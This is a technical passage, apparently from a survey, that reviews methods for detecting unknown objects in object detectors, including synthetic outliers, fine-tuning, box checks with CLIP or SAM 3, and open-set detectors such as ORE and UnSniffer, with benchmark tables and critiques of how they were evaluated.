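Background proposals again performed worse than STUD on both unknown datasets, but the explanations conflict. The VOS paper describes the proposals as too close to known objects, the STUD paper calls them too simple, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that background patches lie too far from the boundary. Some proposals could be too close and others too far, since some cover half a car and others cover empty sky. None of the three papers measured which problem was more common.

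**Generated images.** VOS unknowns are feature vectors, so a developer cannot see what they would look like. Isaac-Medina and Breckon's Dream-Box creates visible unknowns by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace known objects in PASCAL-VOC photographs. One version prompts the generator for an impossible variant of the object's class, such as a melting bus. The other adds random noise to the numerical representation of the class name. Dream-Box trains the region proposal network to treat the replacements as objects, and a separate output to recognise them as unknown from their energy.

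The results were worse than with the plain energy score. FPR95 was 59.4% with the written descriptions and 65.0% with the noisy class names at the best of five noise levels, against 56.9% for energy without retraining. The generated images suggest why the method was hard to get right. At low noise the objects still looked like the original class, and at high noise they no longer looked like objects. Even at the best level, one bus was still recognisably a bus and one dog had disappeared. The detector still learned to treat all of them as unknown. Nobody could have noticed such errors with VOS, because it doesn't generate images.

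### Fine-tuning the detector to ignore unknown objects

Wu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by trying to stop the detector from drawing boxes around unknown objects, so that fewer false detections would reach an OOD check.

They first asked a language model for categories that resemble the known classes in meaning or appearance without belonging to them. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, could share categories. They then collected about 2,000 matching images from Caltech 256, a set of photographs that mostly show one object each, and used an open-vocabulary detector to remove any image that contained a known class. Finally, they trained an existing YOLOv10 for 20 more epochs on its original data plus the new images, with the classification loss

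L = L_known + λ · L_similar

where λ sets the influence of the new images. In L_similar, every object counts as background, so the detector loses points for any known class it reports there.

The table gives the total number of false known-class detections across the near and far test sets described earlier. Wu and colleagues built these sets after an audit found labelling errors in the VOS benchmark. "Check" means a nearest-neighbour OOD check on the detector's output.

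| Detector, known data | Original | Check only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Reduction with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, PASCAL-VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL-VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |
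| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |

The reported 91% cut in false detections for YOLO on BDD100K requires both fine-tuning and the check. Fine-tuning alone achieves 84%, and the check alone achieves 46%. On PASCAL-VOC, fine-tuning removes only about half of the false detections from Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR.

Wu and colleagues trained RT-DETR the same way as YOLO. For Faster R-CNN, they froze the backbone, retrained only the region proposal network and the second stage, and weighted mistakes on the new images ten times as heavily as mistakes on known data. This version relies on the rule described earlier, which discards a box when background has the highest score.

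Training against unknowns lowered YOLO's mAP on BDD100K by about one point. The size of the drop depended on how closely the training unknowns resembled the known classes. In one experiment, the original detector had an mAP of 26.3% and made 770 false detections on near unknowns. Training on the categories with names most similar to those of the known classes lowered mAP to 24.6% and false detections to 143. Training on the least similar of the candidate categories lowered mAP to 25.2% and false detections to 226.

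Wu and colleagues found no noticeable loss of accuracy on small or heavily overlapping objects, but the original detector had an mAP of only 2.8% on small objects, so there was little to lose. During training, they tracked false detections on the test images and selected a version that balanced these false detections against mAP, which may make the results slightly optimistic.

The method can also correct a specific mistake, such as the horses labelled as pedestrians. Fine-tuning on 100 horse photographs reduced false pedestrian detections on other horse photographs from more than 1,000 to roughly 300. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 64 images removed more than 60% of the false detections, and 200 images removed more than 80%. Adding more images helped little. Even with both fine-tuning and a check, the detector still made some errors, such as labelling a white tiger cub as a cat and an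 offshore drilling platform as a boat.

### What suppression loses

A count of false detections can't show whether a detector has learned to recognize moose as unknown or has stopped detecting them. In the earlier audit example, an OOD check could flag at most 70 of the 200 unknown objects. If fine-tuning removed 84% of those 70 detections, about 11 would remain, and the highest possible unknown recall would fall from 35% to about 6%, however good the check.

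For a car, a wrong label may well be safer than no detection. A horse labelled as a pedestrian still gives the planner an obstacle with a position, so the car will probably brake. Suppressing the detection makes more sense when a wrong label causes harm and missing the object does not, as in software that counts pedestrians from street cameras.

VOS was not designed to suppress boxes, and Du and colleagues found that on BDD100K it produced 25% more boxes on unknown data than the ordinary detector. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) did not see this advantage in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They trained VOS on nuImages and tested it on RoadObstacle, a set of street scenes with small objects on the road. VOS found 16 of the 557 unknown objects (2.9%), while an ordinary detector found 142 when any box around an object counted, regardless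 of the box's class label.

Their own method, SynOE-OD, found 474, about 85%. It uses Stable Diffusion to paint unusual objects into street scenes, in place of known objects or on empty road. The open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO then corrects the boxes and identifies failed edits, including 1,307 cases in which Stable Diffusion had replaced a car with another car. The detector being trained learns to box the remaining objects and assign them to an extra "unknown" class.

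This is the same class K + 1 that failed in the VOS experiments. It probably works here because a painted object has pixels and a position, so the whole detector can learn to find it, whereas a virtual feature vector reaches only the class layer. The detector also recognised objects beyond its training list. When Ilyas and colleagues removed from that list the 20 object types that also occurred in the test sets, AP on unknown objects fell by at most 1.5 points for a DETR-style detector.

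Reporting unknown objects also has drawbacks. SynOE-OD made 471 false detections on RoadObstacle, compared with 17 for VOS. Its mAP on known classes was 2.0 points lower than that of the same detector without the extra class, with a drop of 3.5 points for bicycles. Using a quarter of the painted objects preserved most of the benefit, with an AP on RoadObstacle of 46.4% instead of 48.7%, and lowered mAP on known classes by only 0.4 points.

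### Retrain or keep the detector frozen?

The extra computing time is rarely a reason to avoid this training. STUD added an hour to a nine-hour training run, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned YOLO on a single GPU. Testing the new detector is likely to take more work. Retraining can change the boxes and confidences for known objects, so earlier test results no longer apply. A small drop in mAP can also hide a larger one for a rare class such as bicycles. Keeping the detector frozen avoids these problems, and it is the only option for a team that bought its detector without the training data or code.

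If the detector already boxes most unknown objects and the task is only to separate them from known ones, the evidence favours leaving it frozen, above all PLUM's lead over VOS. Synthetic unknowns can still help in that case. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used them to train only a small classifier on a frozen detector's features. It used a language model to find replacements for each known class, such as a mannequin or a scarecrow for a person, and Stable Diffusion to paint them into the training images. It kept the replacements that were most easily confused with the original object in the detector's features. Its FPR95 on the VOS benchmark was lower than that of earlier methods.

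Retraining is worthwhile when the detector itself causes the problem. If an audit shows that it often labels horses as pedestrians, retraining on a few hundred images may remove most of those errors. If it leaves most unknown objects unboxed, training on painted objects with boxes is one of the few remedies. In both cases the developer should repeat the audit afterwards and check which group each object now falls into, because false pedestrians may have decreased only because the horses moved into the "discarded" and "never boxed" groups.

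## Checking detected boxes with a second model

All the checks described so far depend on what one detector has learned, and its features may barely distinguish a cow from an elephant. A second model, trained on far more kinds of object, can supply the missing knowledge without any change to the detector. The system gives this model each detected box and tests whether the content fits any known class or, more strictly, the class that the detector predicted.

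### Comparing a box with class names

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RUNA*, use CLIP, whose common space for images and text also underlies GL-MCM. For each detection, one image encoder receives the contents of the box and another receives the whole image, slightly blurred to emphasise the object. RUNA gives both results equal weight, combines them into one vector z and compares it with a text vector t_k for each known class, such as "a photo of a horse":

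S(x, b) = max_k cos(z, t_k)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. RUNA does not use the class the detector predicted, so a truck labelled as a bus can correctly pass because it resembles a photo of a truck.

CLIP learned mostly from pictures of whole scenes, so RUNA also needs a little training. This training uses ten labelled boxes per class, 100 in all for BDD100K, and adjusts only the final layer that maps box features into the common space. With BDD100K as known data and MS-COCO as unknown data, it lowered FPR95 from 37.0% to 16.9%.

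Without tuning, the FPR95 on the same data was 62.2% using only the box and 39.2% using only the whole image. As Zhang and colleagues argue, context can help identify a half-hidden car. But a possible weakness is that the whole-image encoder is partly separating the two datasets, since BDD100K shows streets and MS-COCO shows all kinds of scenes. The figures were much closer, at 55.3% and 52.5%, when the known data was PASCAL-VOC, whose photographs are more like those in MS-COCO.

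*UNI-OOD* (2026) also builds on CLIP and aims to separate useful context from misleading associations. According to *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026), UNI-OOD uses two identical pairs of image and text encoders to extract the features of the object and its background separately, and computes one score from both. It still needs a few labelled examples of the known classes. Its FPR95 on BDD100K and MS-COCO was 11.3%.

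### Repainting the object

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents RONIN, which needs no examples. Suppose the detector has labelled a deer as a sheep. RONIN erases the central 90% of the box's width and height and uses Stable Diffusion to fill the gap with a sheep. The repainted deer looks like a different animal, whereas a real sheep would look much the same.

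RONIN then compares the original object o, the repainted object r and the class name c:

S(x, b) = sim(o, c)² · sim(o, r) / sim(r, c)

CLIP computes the similarities with the class name, and SimCLRv2, a model trained only on images, computes the similarity between the two pictures. In an invented example, a real sheep has a similarity of 0.30 with the class name and 0.80 with the other picture, and sim(r, c) is 0.30, so the sheep scores 0.24. The deer, with similarities of 0.22 and 0.50 and the same sim(r, c), scores 0.08. Dividing by sim(r, c) corrects for the fact that some class names have a higher similarity with almost any picture than others do.

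Nguyen and colleagues chose the exponent of 2 after comparing several settings on the benchmark itself. With both exponents set to 1, FPR95 for PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO was 35.5% instead of 25.4%, so the published figure is probably somewhat lower than it would be on new data.

The RONIN paper also includes a small test of near unknowns, with pairs such as horse and zebra or dog and fox. RONIN reached an FPR95 of 7.8%, which fell to 5.7% when the prompt also listed five similar animals that the repainted object should not resemble. The test had 265 detections of unknown objects, so the improvement amounts to about six detections. Oddly, FPR95 was lower on near unknowns than on the ordinary benchmark. The test images may have shown larger objects, which would help because RONIN often fails to repaint small, hidden or badly lit ones.

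RONIN also rejected 8.4% of the 1,007 known objects in its PASCAL-VOC test. For BDD100K, the paper gives a rejection rate of 4.33% and a recall of 96.67%. These should add up to 100% but add up to 101%, so at least one is wrong.

### Looking for the predicted class in the same place

SAM3-O2D2 does not compare features. It uses SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025), a model trained at Meta to take a short noun phrase and return a box, a mask and a confidence for every matching object in an image. The training data include hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are absent from the image but easy to confuse with something in it. Adding 30 of these per image raised the correlation between predicted and actual presence from 0.44 to 0.68. Checking an elephant labelled "cow" requires this ability to determine that no cow is there.

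The check has four steps:

1. List the different classes that the detector has reported in the image.
2. Prompt SAM 3 once with each class name.
3. For each detection, keep the SAM 3 boxes of the same class that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.2.
4. Use the highest SAM 3 confidence among these boxes as the ID score, or 0 if there are none, and accept the detection if the score reaches the cut-off γ.

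Görnhardt and colleagues illustrate this with an image of an elephant and a car. The detector labels the car correctly but labels the elephant a cow. When prompted with "car", SAM 3 returns a box in the same place as the detector's, so the check accepts the car. When prompted with "cow", it returns no box around the elephant, so the check flags the elephant as unknown. The reason for each decision is easier to inspect than a distance between feature vectors.

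The table compares the four methods on the VOS benchmark. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNA, tuned | 92.48 / 30.67 | 93.63 / 26.07 | 93.92 / 16.85 | 96.76 / 9.95 |
| UNI-OOD, tuned | 95.07 / 22.24 | 96.25 / 14.30 | 95.91 / 11.32 | 98.52 / 3.68 |
| RONIN | 92.31 / 25.36 | 93.10 / 18.91 | 92.90 / 26.03 | 91.90 / 23.33 |
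| SAM3-O2D2 | 97.52 / 6.56 | 94.62 / 16.52 | 98.46 / 4.55 | 98.40 / 5.00 |

SAM3-O2D2 beats RONIN in every comparison. It clearly beats UNI-OOD on MS-COCO but is slightly behind it on OpenImages. The rows are not strictly comparable, because RUNA checked boxes from a Faster R-CNN, while RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 checked boxes from Deformable DETR. A second model does not always improve results much on Faster R-CNN either. RUNA has a better (lower) FPR95 than PLUM in all four combinations but a worse (lower) AUROC in three.

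The results for RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 also come from small samples of 200 images from BDD100K and 400 from each of the other datasets. Görnhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison on the full test sets. With BDD100K as known data and MS-COCO as unknown data, RONIN's FPR95 rose to 57.9%, while SAM3-O2D2's stayed at 5.3%.

Object size explains some of the difference between RONIN and SAM3-O2D2. With PASCAL-VOC as known data and MS-COCO as unknown data, RONIN had an AUROC of 94.7% for large objects but 51.1% for small ones, about the same as guessing. SAM3-O2D2 had an AUROC of 98.3% for large objects and 90.8% for small ones, with an FPR95 of 21.7% for small objects.

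### Why a loose match looks good

An IoU of 0.2 is a weak requirement. Two boxes of equal size still meet it when one is shifted sideways by two thirds of its width. Yet Görnhardt and colleagues got even better benchmark results with a threshold of 0, which accepts a match anywhere in the image:

| Known data, unknown data | FPR95 at IoU ≥ 0.2 | FPR95 at IoU ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | 6.56% | 5.20% |
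| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 16.52% | 12.01% |
| BDD100K, MS-COCO | 4.55% | 1.99% |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 5.00% | 0.71% |

With a threshold of 0, the second model checks for the predicted class anywhere in the image. This works on the benchmark because its images with unknown objects are not supposed to contain any known ones. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow, there should be no real cow elsewhere in the image to confirm the wrong label. On images of known objects, a looser match can only help, by confirming a few more of them.

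If there is also a real cow at the other end of the field, SAM 3 might find it with a confidence of, say, 0.9. With an overlap threshold of 0, the elephant labelled "cow" receives that 0.9 and passes. With a threshold of 0.2, the distant cow doesn't count and the elephant still scores 0. But if the cow is close enough for its box to overlap the elephant's sufficiently, the elephant passes even at 0.2.

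SAM 3's scoring could make mixed images even harder. It multiplies each box's score by a presence score, which estimates how likely the class is to occur anywhere in the image. Suppose the elephant's box gets 0.6 for "cow". If the image contains no cow and the presence score is 0.1, the box's final score is 0.06. If there is also a real cow in the image, the presence score might be 0.95, and the elephant's final score would be 0.57.

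Görnhardt and colleagues also tested mixed images, using the full MS-COCO validation set and a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC. They counted a detection as known if it overlapped a labelled object of the predicted class, and as unknown if it overlapped an object outside the class list. An overlap threshold of 0.2 now did better than 0, with an FPR95 of 16.2% against 20.6%, while RONIN had 51.2%. For a street with both known and unknown objects, 16.2% is a more realistic estimate than 6.6%, and a developer should choose the overlap threshold using such mixed images.

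When Görnhardt and colleagues moved box edges by up to a quarter of the box's width or height, SAM3-O2D2's FPR95 stayed at 6.6%, while RONIN's rose from 27.8% to 34.6%. The benchmark also limits what this test can show about imprecise boxes, because SAM3-O2D2 hardly depends on position when the unknown object has no object of a known class nearby. A crowded scene would therefore be a stricter test.

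### What the false alarms contain

At the usual cut-off, the check rejects 5.00% of the detections in the PASCAL-VOC images. Görnhardt and colleagues sorted these rejections by cause. SAM 3 had failed to confirm a real, correctly named object in 0.27% of all detections. The other 4.73% were detector errors, such as a wrong class or an empty box, so nearly 95% of the supposed false alarms were correct rejections.

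However, they were not warnings about unknown objects. SAM3-O2D2 will probably also flag the truck labelled as a bus, because it tests whether the label is right, not whether the object belongs to a known class. Görnhardt and colleagues expect separating unknown objects from ordinary detector errors to be the easier part, but they don't test this. A team collecting examples of new classes needs this distinction, though a planner that brakes for any doubtful box may not.

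Detector errors also affect FPR95. If a less accurate detector made errors in 8% of its detections, a cut-off that accepts 95% would have to accept some of those errors, along with more unknown objects. If more than 5% of detections scored exactly 0, the cut-off would drop to 0 and the check would accept everything. Setting γ only on detections that match a labelled object of the predicted class avoids this.

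Most of the remaining errors come from how class names are interpreted. SAM 3 did not confirm one chair because it looked more like an armchair, and it accepted a pineapple that the detector had called a potted plant. In OpenImages, some apparent errors were known objects that the test treats as unknown. This labelling problem may partly explain the weaker result there.

Carion and colleagues acknowledge that noun phrases can be ambiguous. "Mouse" may refer to an animal or a device, and "rider" is also ambiguous for a road detector. A developer can try several wordings on labelled known objects and keep the one that SAM 3 confirms most often. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest adding adjectives. Spelling may also matter. The supplement to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* reports replacing "aeroplane" with "airplane" to suit CLIP.

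This trial is most important for specialised classes, because if the second model can't find the known objects, the check will flag them all. Without further training, SAM 3 had an average AP of 15.2% on a collection of 100 detection datasets from different fields, with 9.0% on industrial images and 2.6% on medical ones.

### What "unknown" means for a broadly trained model

An elephant is unknown to a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, but SAM 3's training data almost certainly included elephants. Its main training set has 4 million distinct phrases and 52 million masks, and Carion and colleagues added 15 external datasets. Most of the "unknown" classes in the VOS benchmark are everyday objects that such data would cover. The check is therefore "zero-shot" only in the sense that nobody trained it on examples for this task, and the second model may still have seen the objects during its own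 training.

The detector's class list decides what counts as unknown, so it is fair to use a second model that can recognize elephants to help spot one. But a high benchmark score on elephants is weak evidence of how well the method will detect an object that is also rare in the second model's training data, such as an unusual piece of farm machinery on the road.

*OODBench* (2026) argues that category-based definitions of OOD are inadequate for vision-language models because it is unclear what these models know. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for each model. They paired 30,752 images with concepts from a list of 560 phrases and counted a concept as recognised if its similarity to the image exceeded a cut-off set separately for each of 37 models. Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. On a harder subset, models from 2022 averaged 48.4%, models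 from 2023 41.1% and models from 2025 52.4%, so a newer model is not necessarily a better choice.

These recognition rates don't measure how often a box check would be wrong, because Luo and colleagues deliberately selected unusual images and a second model doesn't have to name an object to reject it. For example, SAM 3 could fail to recognise a pangolin and still correctly find no cow. The dangerous error occurs when the second model also mistakes an unfamiliar object for the predicted class, as with the pineapple. A developer could measure how often this happens by testing objects that are probably missing from the second model's training data, such as new vehicle types, and reporting those results separately from results for common objects.

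### Running cost and missing boxes

A second model has to run alongside the detector and share its memory. Excluding the detector's own running time, SAM3-O2D2 took about 0.1 seconds per frame on average on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 0.48 seconds for the fastest version of RONIN. SAM 3's image encoder takes 63.4 ms regardless of what the detector finds, and prompting adds 36.0 ms for one class, 48.8 ms for two or 53.1 ms for three. At ten frames a second, the 100 ms available per frame is just enough to prompt for one class.

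SAM3-O2D2 and RONIN slow down as the number of predicted classes grows, because they process all boxes of a class together. RONIN needs about 32 trillion operations for one class and 97 trillion for three, whereas SAM3-O2D2 needs 4.3 and 4.9 trillion. RUNA has to encode every box, so more boxes make it slower. Its box encoder took 84 ms for one image and 410 ms for ten. Nguyen and colleagues point out that speed matters less when people process images later, as with wildlife cameras.

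Görnhardt and colleagues propose using SAM3-O2D2 to check only the three predicted classes with the lowest average confidence and accepting all other detections. This reduced benchmark performance only slightly, but most of the benchmark images had at most one predicted class, while a street scene may easily have five. If the detector labels a moose as a bus with a confidence of 0.96 and reports no other bus, the limit could leave "bus" unchecked and let through the kind of confident error that the check should catch.

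None of the four methods adds a box to the detector's output. The detector returned no boxes for 37% to 76% of the benchmark's unknown images, depending on the datasets, so SAM3-O2D2 had nothing to check in those images. AUROC and FPR95 exclude them.

In the earlier audit example, the detector assigned a known class to 70 of 200 unknown objects. At the benchmark's FPR95 of 6.6%, SAM3-O2D2 would flag about 65 of those 70, compared with 39 for PLUM. At the FPR95 of 16.2% measured on mixed images, SAM3-O2D2 would flag about 59, for an unknown recall of 29%.

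## Finding unknown objects that the detector leaves unboxed

A box check cannot assess a moose that has no box. In the earlier audit example, it could not assess 130 of the 200 unknown objects, because the detector discarded the boxes for 50 of them and never drew boxes for the other 80. Finding these objects requires a detector that proposes and keeps boxes for objects of any class, which is the task of open-set object detection.

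### Pseudo-labels for unlabelled objects

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more ambitious version of the task. An open-world detector first labels unfamiliar objects as unknown. People then name the ones that interest them, and the detector learns those classes without forgetting the old ones. Only the first step is relevant to this section.

Their detector, ORE, is a modified Faster R-CNN. During training, it uses the high objectness scores that the region proposal network often gives to unlabelled objects:

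1. It ranks the proposals that overlap no labelled object by objectness and labels the top k as "unknown". Such automatic labels are called pseudo-labels.
2. It pulls the feature vectors of each class together, with "unknown" as one of the classes, and pushes different classes apart.
3. It compares the energies of known and unknown objects in a held-out set. In use, it labels a box as unknown if its energy fits the unknown objects better.

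The pseudo-labels are guesses. If k is five and a street image contains two unlabelled objects, a bin and a bench, the other three labels go to patches of road or parts of buildings. The objects that the proposal network has most thoroughly learned to treat as background never receive a label.

With the twenty PASCAL-VOC classes as known, an ordinary Faster R-CNN mislabeled 13,396 unknown objects as known classes. ORE reduced this to 8,234 and kept the mAP at about 56%. Without the energy step the count was 12,064, so the pseudo-labels and clustering alone removed only a tenth of Faster R-CNN's errors.

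The energy step needs a held-out set with labelled unknown objects, which open-world detection was supposed to do without. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that ORE also continued to train on that set. Without this extra training, its mAP on known classes fell from 58.5% to 54.0%, and it labelled many known objects as unknown. The paper also introduced OpenDet, which needs no labelled unknowns. It packs the features of each known class tightly together, which leaves more space between the classes for unknown objects.

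Later methods choose their pseudo-labels more carefully. UNKAD, by Fontanel and colleagues, labels a proposal as unknown only if its objectness is at least one standard deviation above the average for proposals on known objects. It has no fixed k, so some images contribute no pseudo-labels. The rule is strict, since only about one in six proposals on known objects would pass it if the scores followed a normal distribution.

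In *Open-set object detection*, Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) located unlabelled objects with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They grouped image regions with similar DINOv2 features, dropped the largest group as probable background, and drew boxes around the most strongly activated regions in the remaining groups. They used these boxes to retrain OW-DETR, a transformer-based detector that also relies on pseudo-labels. OW-DETR's unknown recall on a mix of PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO images rose from 13.4% to 36.0%.

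Pseudo-labels work best when the unknown objects appear, unlabelled, in the training images. Street datasets usually contain litter bins, for example, but not moose. To test the harder case, where the unknown objects are absent, Ammar and colleagues built OpenImagesRoad from road photographs, with 50 known and 113 unknown classes, and kept every image with an unknown object out of training.

On test images that contained only unknown objects, OpenDet had an AP of 45.4% for boxing the objects and labelling them unknown, and the improved OW-DETR had 9.0%. When boxes counted whatever their label, OpenDet had 32.5% and the improved OW-DETR had 56.4%. The improved OW-DETR, which uses pseudo-labels, was therefore better at locating objects but worse at telling unknown ones from known ones. OpenDet's AP fell to 32.5% partly because it put two boxes on the same object, one labelled known and one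 labelled unknown.

When the test also included images with known objects, OpenDet's AP for unknown objects fell from 45.4% to 9.3%. In that test, known objects wrongly labeled unknown also count as errors, which probably explains much of the drop. Street scenes almost always contain known objects, so 9.3% is the more realistic figure for driving.

### Learning how well a box fits

A detector can also avoid guessing which unlabelled regions are objects. In *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection*, Liang, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained an objectness score only on known objects, without background boxes. An unlabelled moose in a training image is therefore not used as an example of either an object or background when training the score.

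Their detector, UnSniffer, is also based on Faster R-CNN. For the new score, it uses only proposals that substantially overlap a labelled object. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 should score 1, and the tighter of two such boxes should score slightly higher. A box that covers only a horse's head, or the horse and half the field, should score below 0.5. The score therefore measures whether a box encloses something completely, and Liang and colleagues expect this to carry over to objects of other classes.

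UnSniffer also adds a loss that lowers the energy-based ID score of the 100 proposals that look least like any known class, which are mostly background. Instead of applying non-maximum suppression, it groups the high-scoring proposals by overlap and keeps the best box in each group. It uses an energy score like that of VOS to separate known objects from unknown ones.

MS-COCO leaves many objects unlabelled, so Liang and colleagues built two test sets by having students outline whatever they took for an object at first glance. COCO-OOD has 504 images with 1,655 unknown objects and no known ones, and COCO-Mixed has 897 images with 2,533 unknown and 2,658 known objects. All figures in the table are percentages. The mAP is for known classes on PASCAL-VOC, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The other cells give precision, then recall, for unknown objects.

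| Method | mAP, known | COCO-OOD | COCO-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 47.4 | 26.0 / 37.7 | 16.7 / 17.1 |
| VOS | 46.9 | 29.1 / 34.8 | 18.4 / 16.3 |
| OW-DETR | 42.0 | 3.0 / 38.0 | 1.4 / 16.1 |
| ORE | 24.3 | 15.3 / 78.2 | 10.3 / 59.2 |
| UnSniffer | 46.4 | 43.3 / 53.5 | 22.2 / 40.9 |

ORE has by far the highest recall, but its precision is low. On COCO-OOD, the figures imply about 14 false "unknown" boxes per image for ORE, 40 for OW-DETR and 2 for UnSniffer. ORE's mAP on known classes was also half the 48.3% that an ordinary Faster R-CNN reached.

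The effects of UnSniffer's parts overlap. On COCO-OOD, a version without any of them had an AP of 6.6% for unknown objects. Adding only the new objectness score raised this to 47.9%, and adding only the extra loss raised it to 44.2%. The complete system had an AP of 45.4%. Grouping the boxes cuts the false detections, raising precision from 23.4% to 43.3%, but it lowered recall from 63.2% to 53.5%.

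NEST applies a similar idea at the last step of detection, where the limit of 100 boxes per image had removed most unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues added a ranker that predicts each box's IoU with the nearest object. They trained it only on boxes that overlap a labelled object well enough, and used its scores to choose which 100 boxes to keep.

Unknown recall rose from 0.5% to 43.5%, while the mAP on known classes was 62.4%, compared with 63.3% for a detector without an "unknown" output. Most of the gain in recall doesn't depend on the ranker, since reversing the original order to put boxes with low "not known" scores first gave a recall of 37.6%. NEST uses more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects than earlier detectors do, but with equal numbers of "unknown" boxes, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as each of them.

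NEST also sorts unknown objects into broad groups such as "animal" or "vehicle", which a planner could use to predict whether an obstacle may move. In a test with 60 known and 20 unknown classes, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, or 26.7% of all unknown objects in the images.

### Rescoring the boxes of a frozen detector

All these methods train or retrain a detector. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, left a Deformable DETR unchanged and trained only a small model to decide which of its boxes contain objects. Their method, NAN-SPOT, uses the negative-aware norm (NAN) of a box's feature vector z:

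NAN(z) = Σ_i |z_i| / (number of entries with z_i > 0)

The vectors (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a sum of 4, but their NANs are 2 and 1, respectively. Strong activity in a few entries therefore gives a high NAN. Negative entries raise it further because they add to the sum but not to the count.

The norm comes from image classification, where it separates known from unknown images. In a detector, it responded to objects in general. It placed unknown objects closer to known ones, and farther from background, than the detector's confidence did. But it was also high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the image edge. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to recognise objects from five numbers: the norm, the confidence, the box size and two distances from the image edge.

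A box with high confidence keeps its known class, a box with low confidence but high objectness is labeled "unknown", and the rest count as background. The random forest was trained on 80% of the 504 COCO-OOD images, and the remaining 20% were used to choose the confidence threshold. This took about a minute, while the detectors it was compared with took 140 to 476 GPU hours.

The test set, COCO-Open, is a relabelled version of COCO-Mixed without the ambiguous images. It has 890 images with 4,943 known and 1,853 unknown objects, where known means any of the 80 MS-COCO classes. Recall is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The last column counts unknown objects that received a known-class label.

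| Method | mAP, known | Unknown recall | Unknown labelled as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 45.7% | 13.5% | 3,755 |
| CAT | 49.9% | 9.6% | 4,131 |
| PROB | 48.4% | 37.6% | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.6% | 37.5% | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 49.3% | 39.2% | 308 |

NAN-SPOT's recall is only 1.6 points higher than PROB's. Removing the norm from the same random forest lowers recall by 1.8 points, to 37.4%. The improvement in the last column is larger, but that count depends on the confidence threshold.

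The comparison also somewhat favours the random forest, which was trained on images in which people had labelled the unknown objects. Those images come from MS-COCO, like the test images. A team with a different camera would probably have to label a few hundred images of its own, which is still much less work than retraining a detector.

Recall doesn't measure how many false boxes a detector predicts along with the correct ones, and Zhang and colleagues give no precision for unknown objects. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a detector can raise its unknown recall simply by predicting more boxes, so evaluators often allow at most 100 per image. NAN-SPOT's test uses this limit too, but COCO-Open has fewer than eight labelled objects per image, so more than 90 of the 100 boxes could be false.

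For driving, the only evidence is a few example pictures, in which NAN-SPOT marked road barriers and a small roadside structure as unknown and still found the main cars and people. This is encouraging, but far too little to estimate an error rate.

### Which things count as objects

A detector that should find every unknown object needs some definition of "object". Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, argue that no such definition exists. A car's wheel, mirror or headlight could each be an object, depending on the application. Image classification avoids this problem because each image is simply known or unknown, but a detector has to decide what deserves a box. They distinguish three tasks:

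- **OSOD-I:** detect known objects without mistaking unknown ones for them.
- **OSOD-II:** detect known objects and also every unknown object, whatever its class.
- **OSOD-III:** detect known objects and also unknown ones from the same super-class, such as animals.

Hosoya and colleagues consider OSOD-II ill-posed because nobody can specify in advance what the detector should find. In OSOD-III, every box has a clear correct answer. For example, an app trained on some animal species should flag a new species and ignore a new kind of chair.

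COCO-Mixed and COCO-Open show how large the ambiguity can be. With the 80 MS-COCO classes as known, the original annotations contain 433 unknown objects, while Zhang and colleagues found 1,853 in nearly the same images. A detector that boxed all 1,853 would have a precision of about 23% when evaluated against the original annotations. Zhang and colleagues still removed images such as a bowl of soup, where they couldn't say whether each piece of vegetable was an object.

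Hosoya and colleagues tested OSOD-III on animals, vehicles, bird species and traffic signs, treating some classes in each group as unknown. They compared three dedicated methods with a simple one that takes each box from an ordinary detector, divides its highest class score by its second highest, and labels the box unknown if the ratio is below a cut-off. A zebra with scores of 0.6 for horse and 0.3 for cow has a ratio of 2, so a cut-off of 4 would label it unknown. The table gives the average AP for unknown objects in percent. FCOS is a one-stage detector.

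| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 0.4 |
| VOS | 6.1 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| OpenDet | 33.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 | 9.9 |
| Score ratio, Faster R-CNN | 34.2 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
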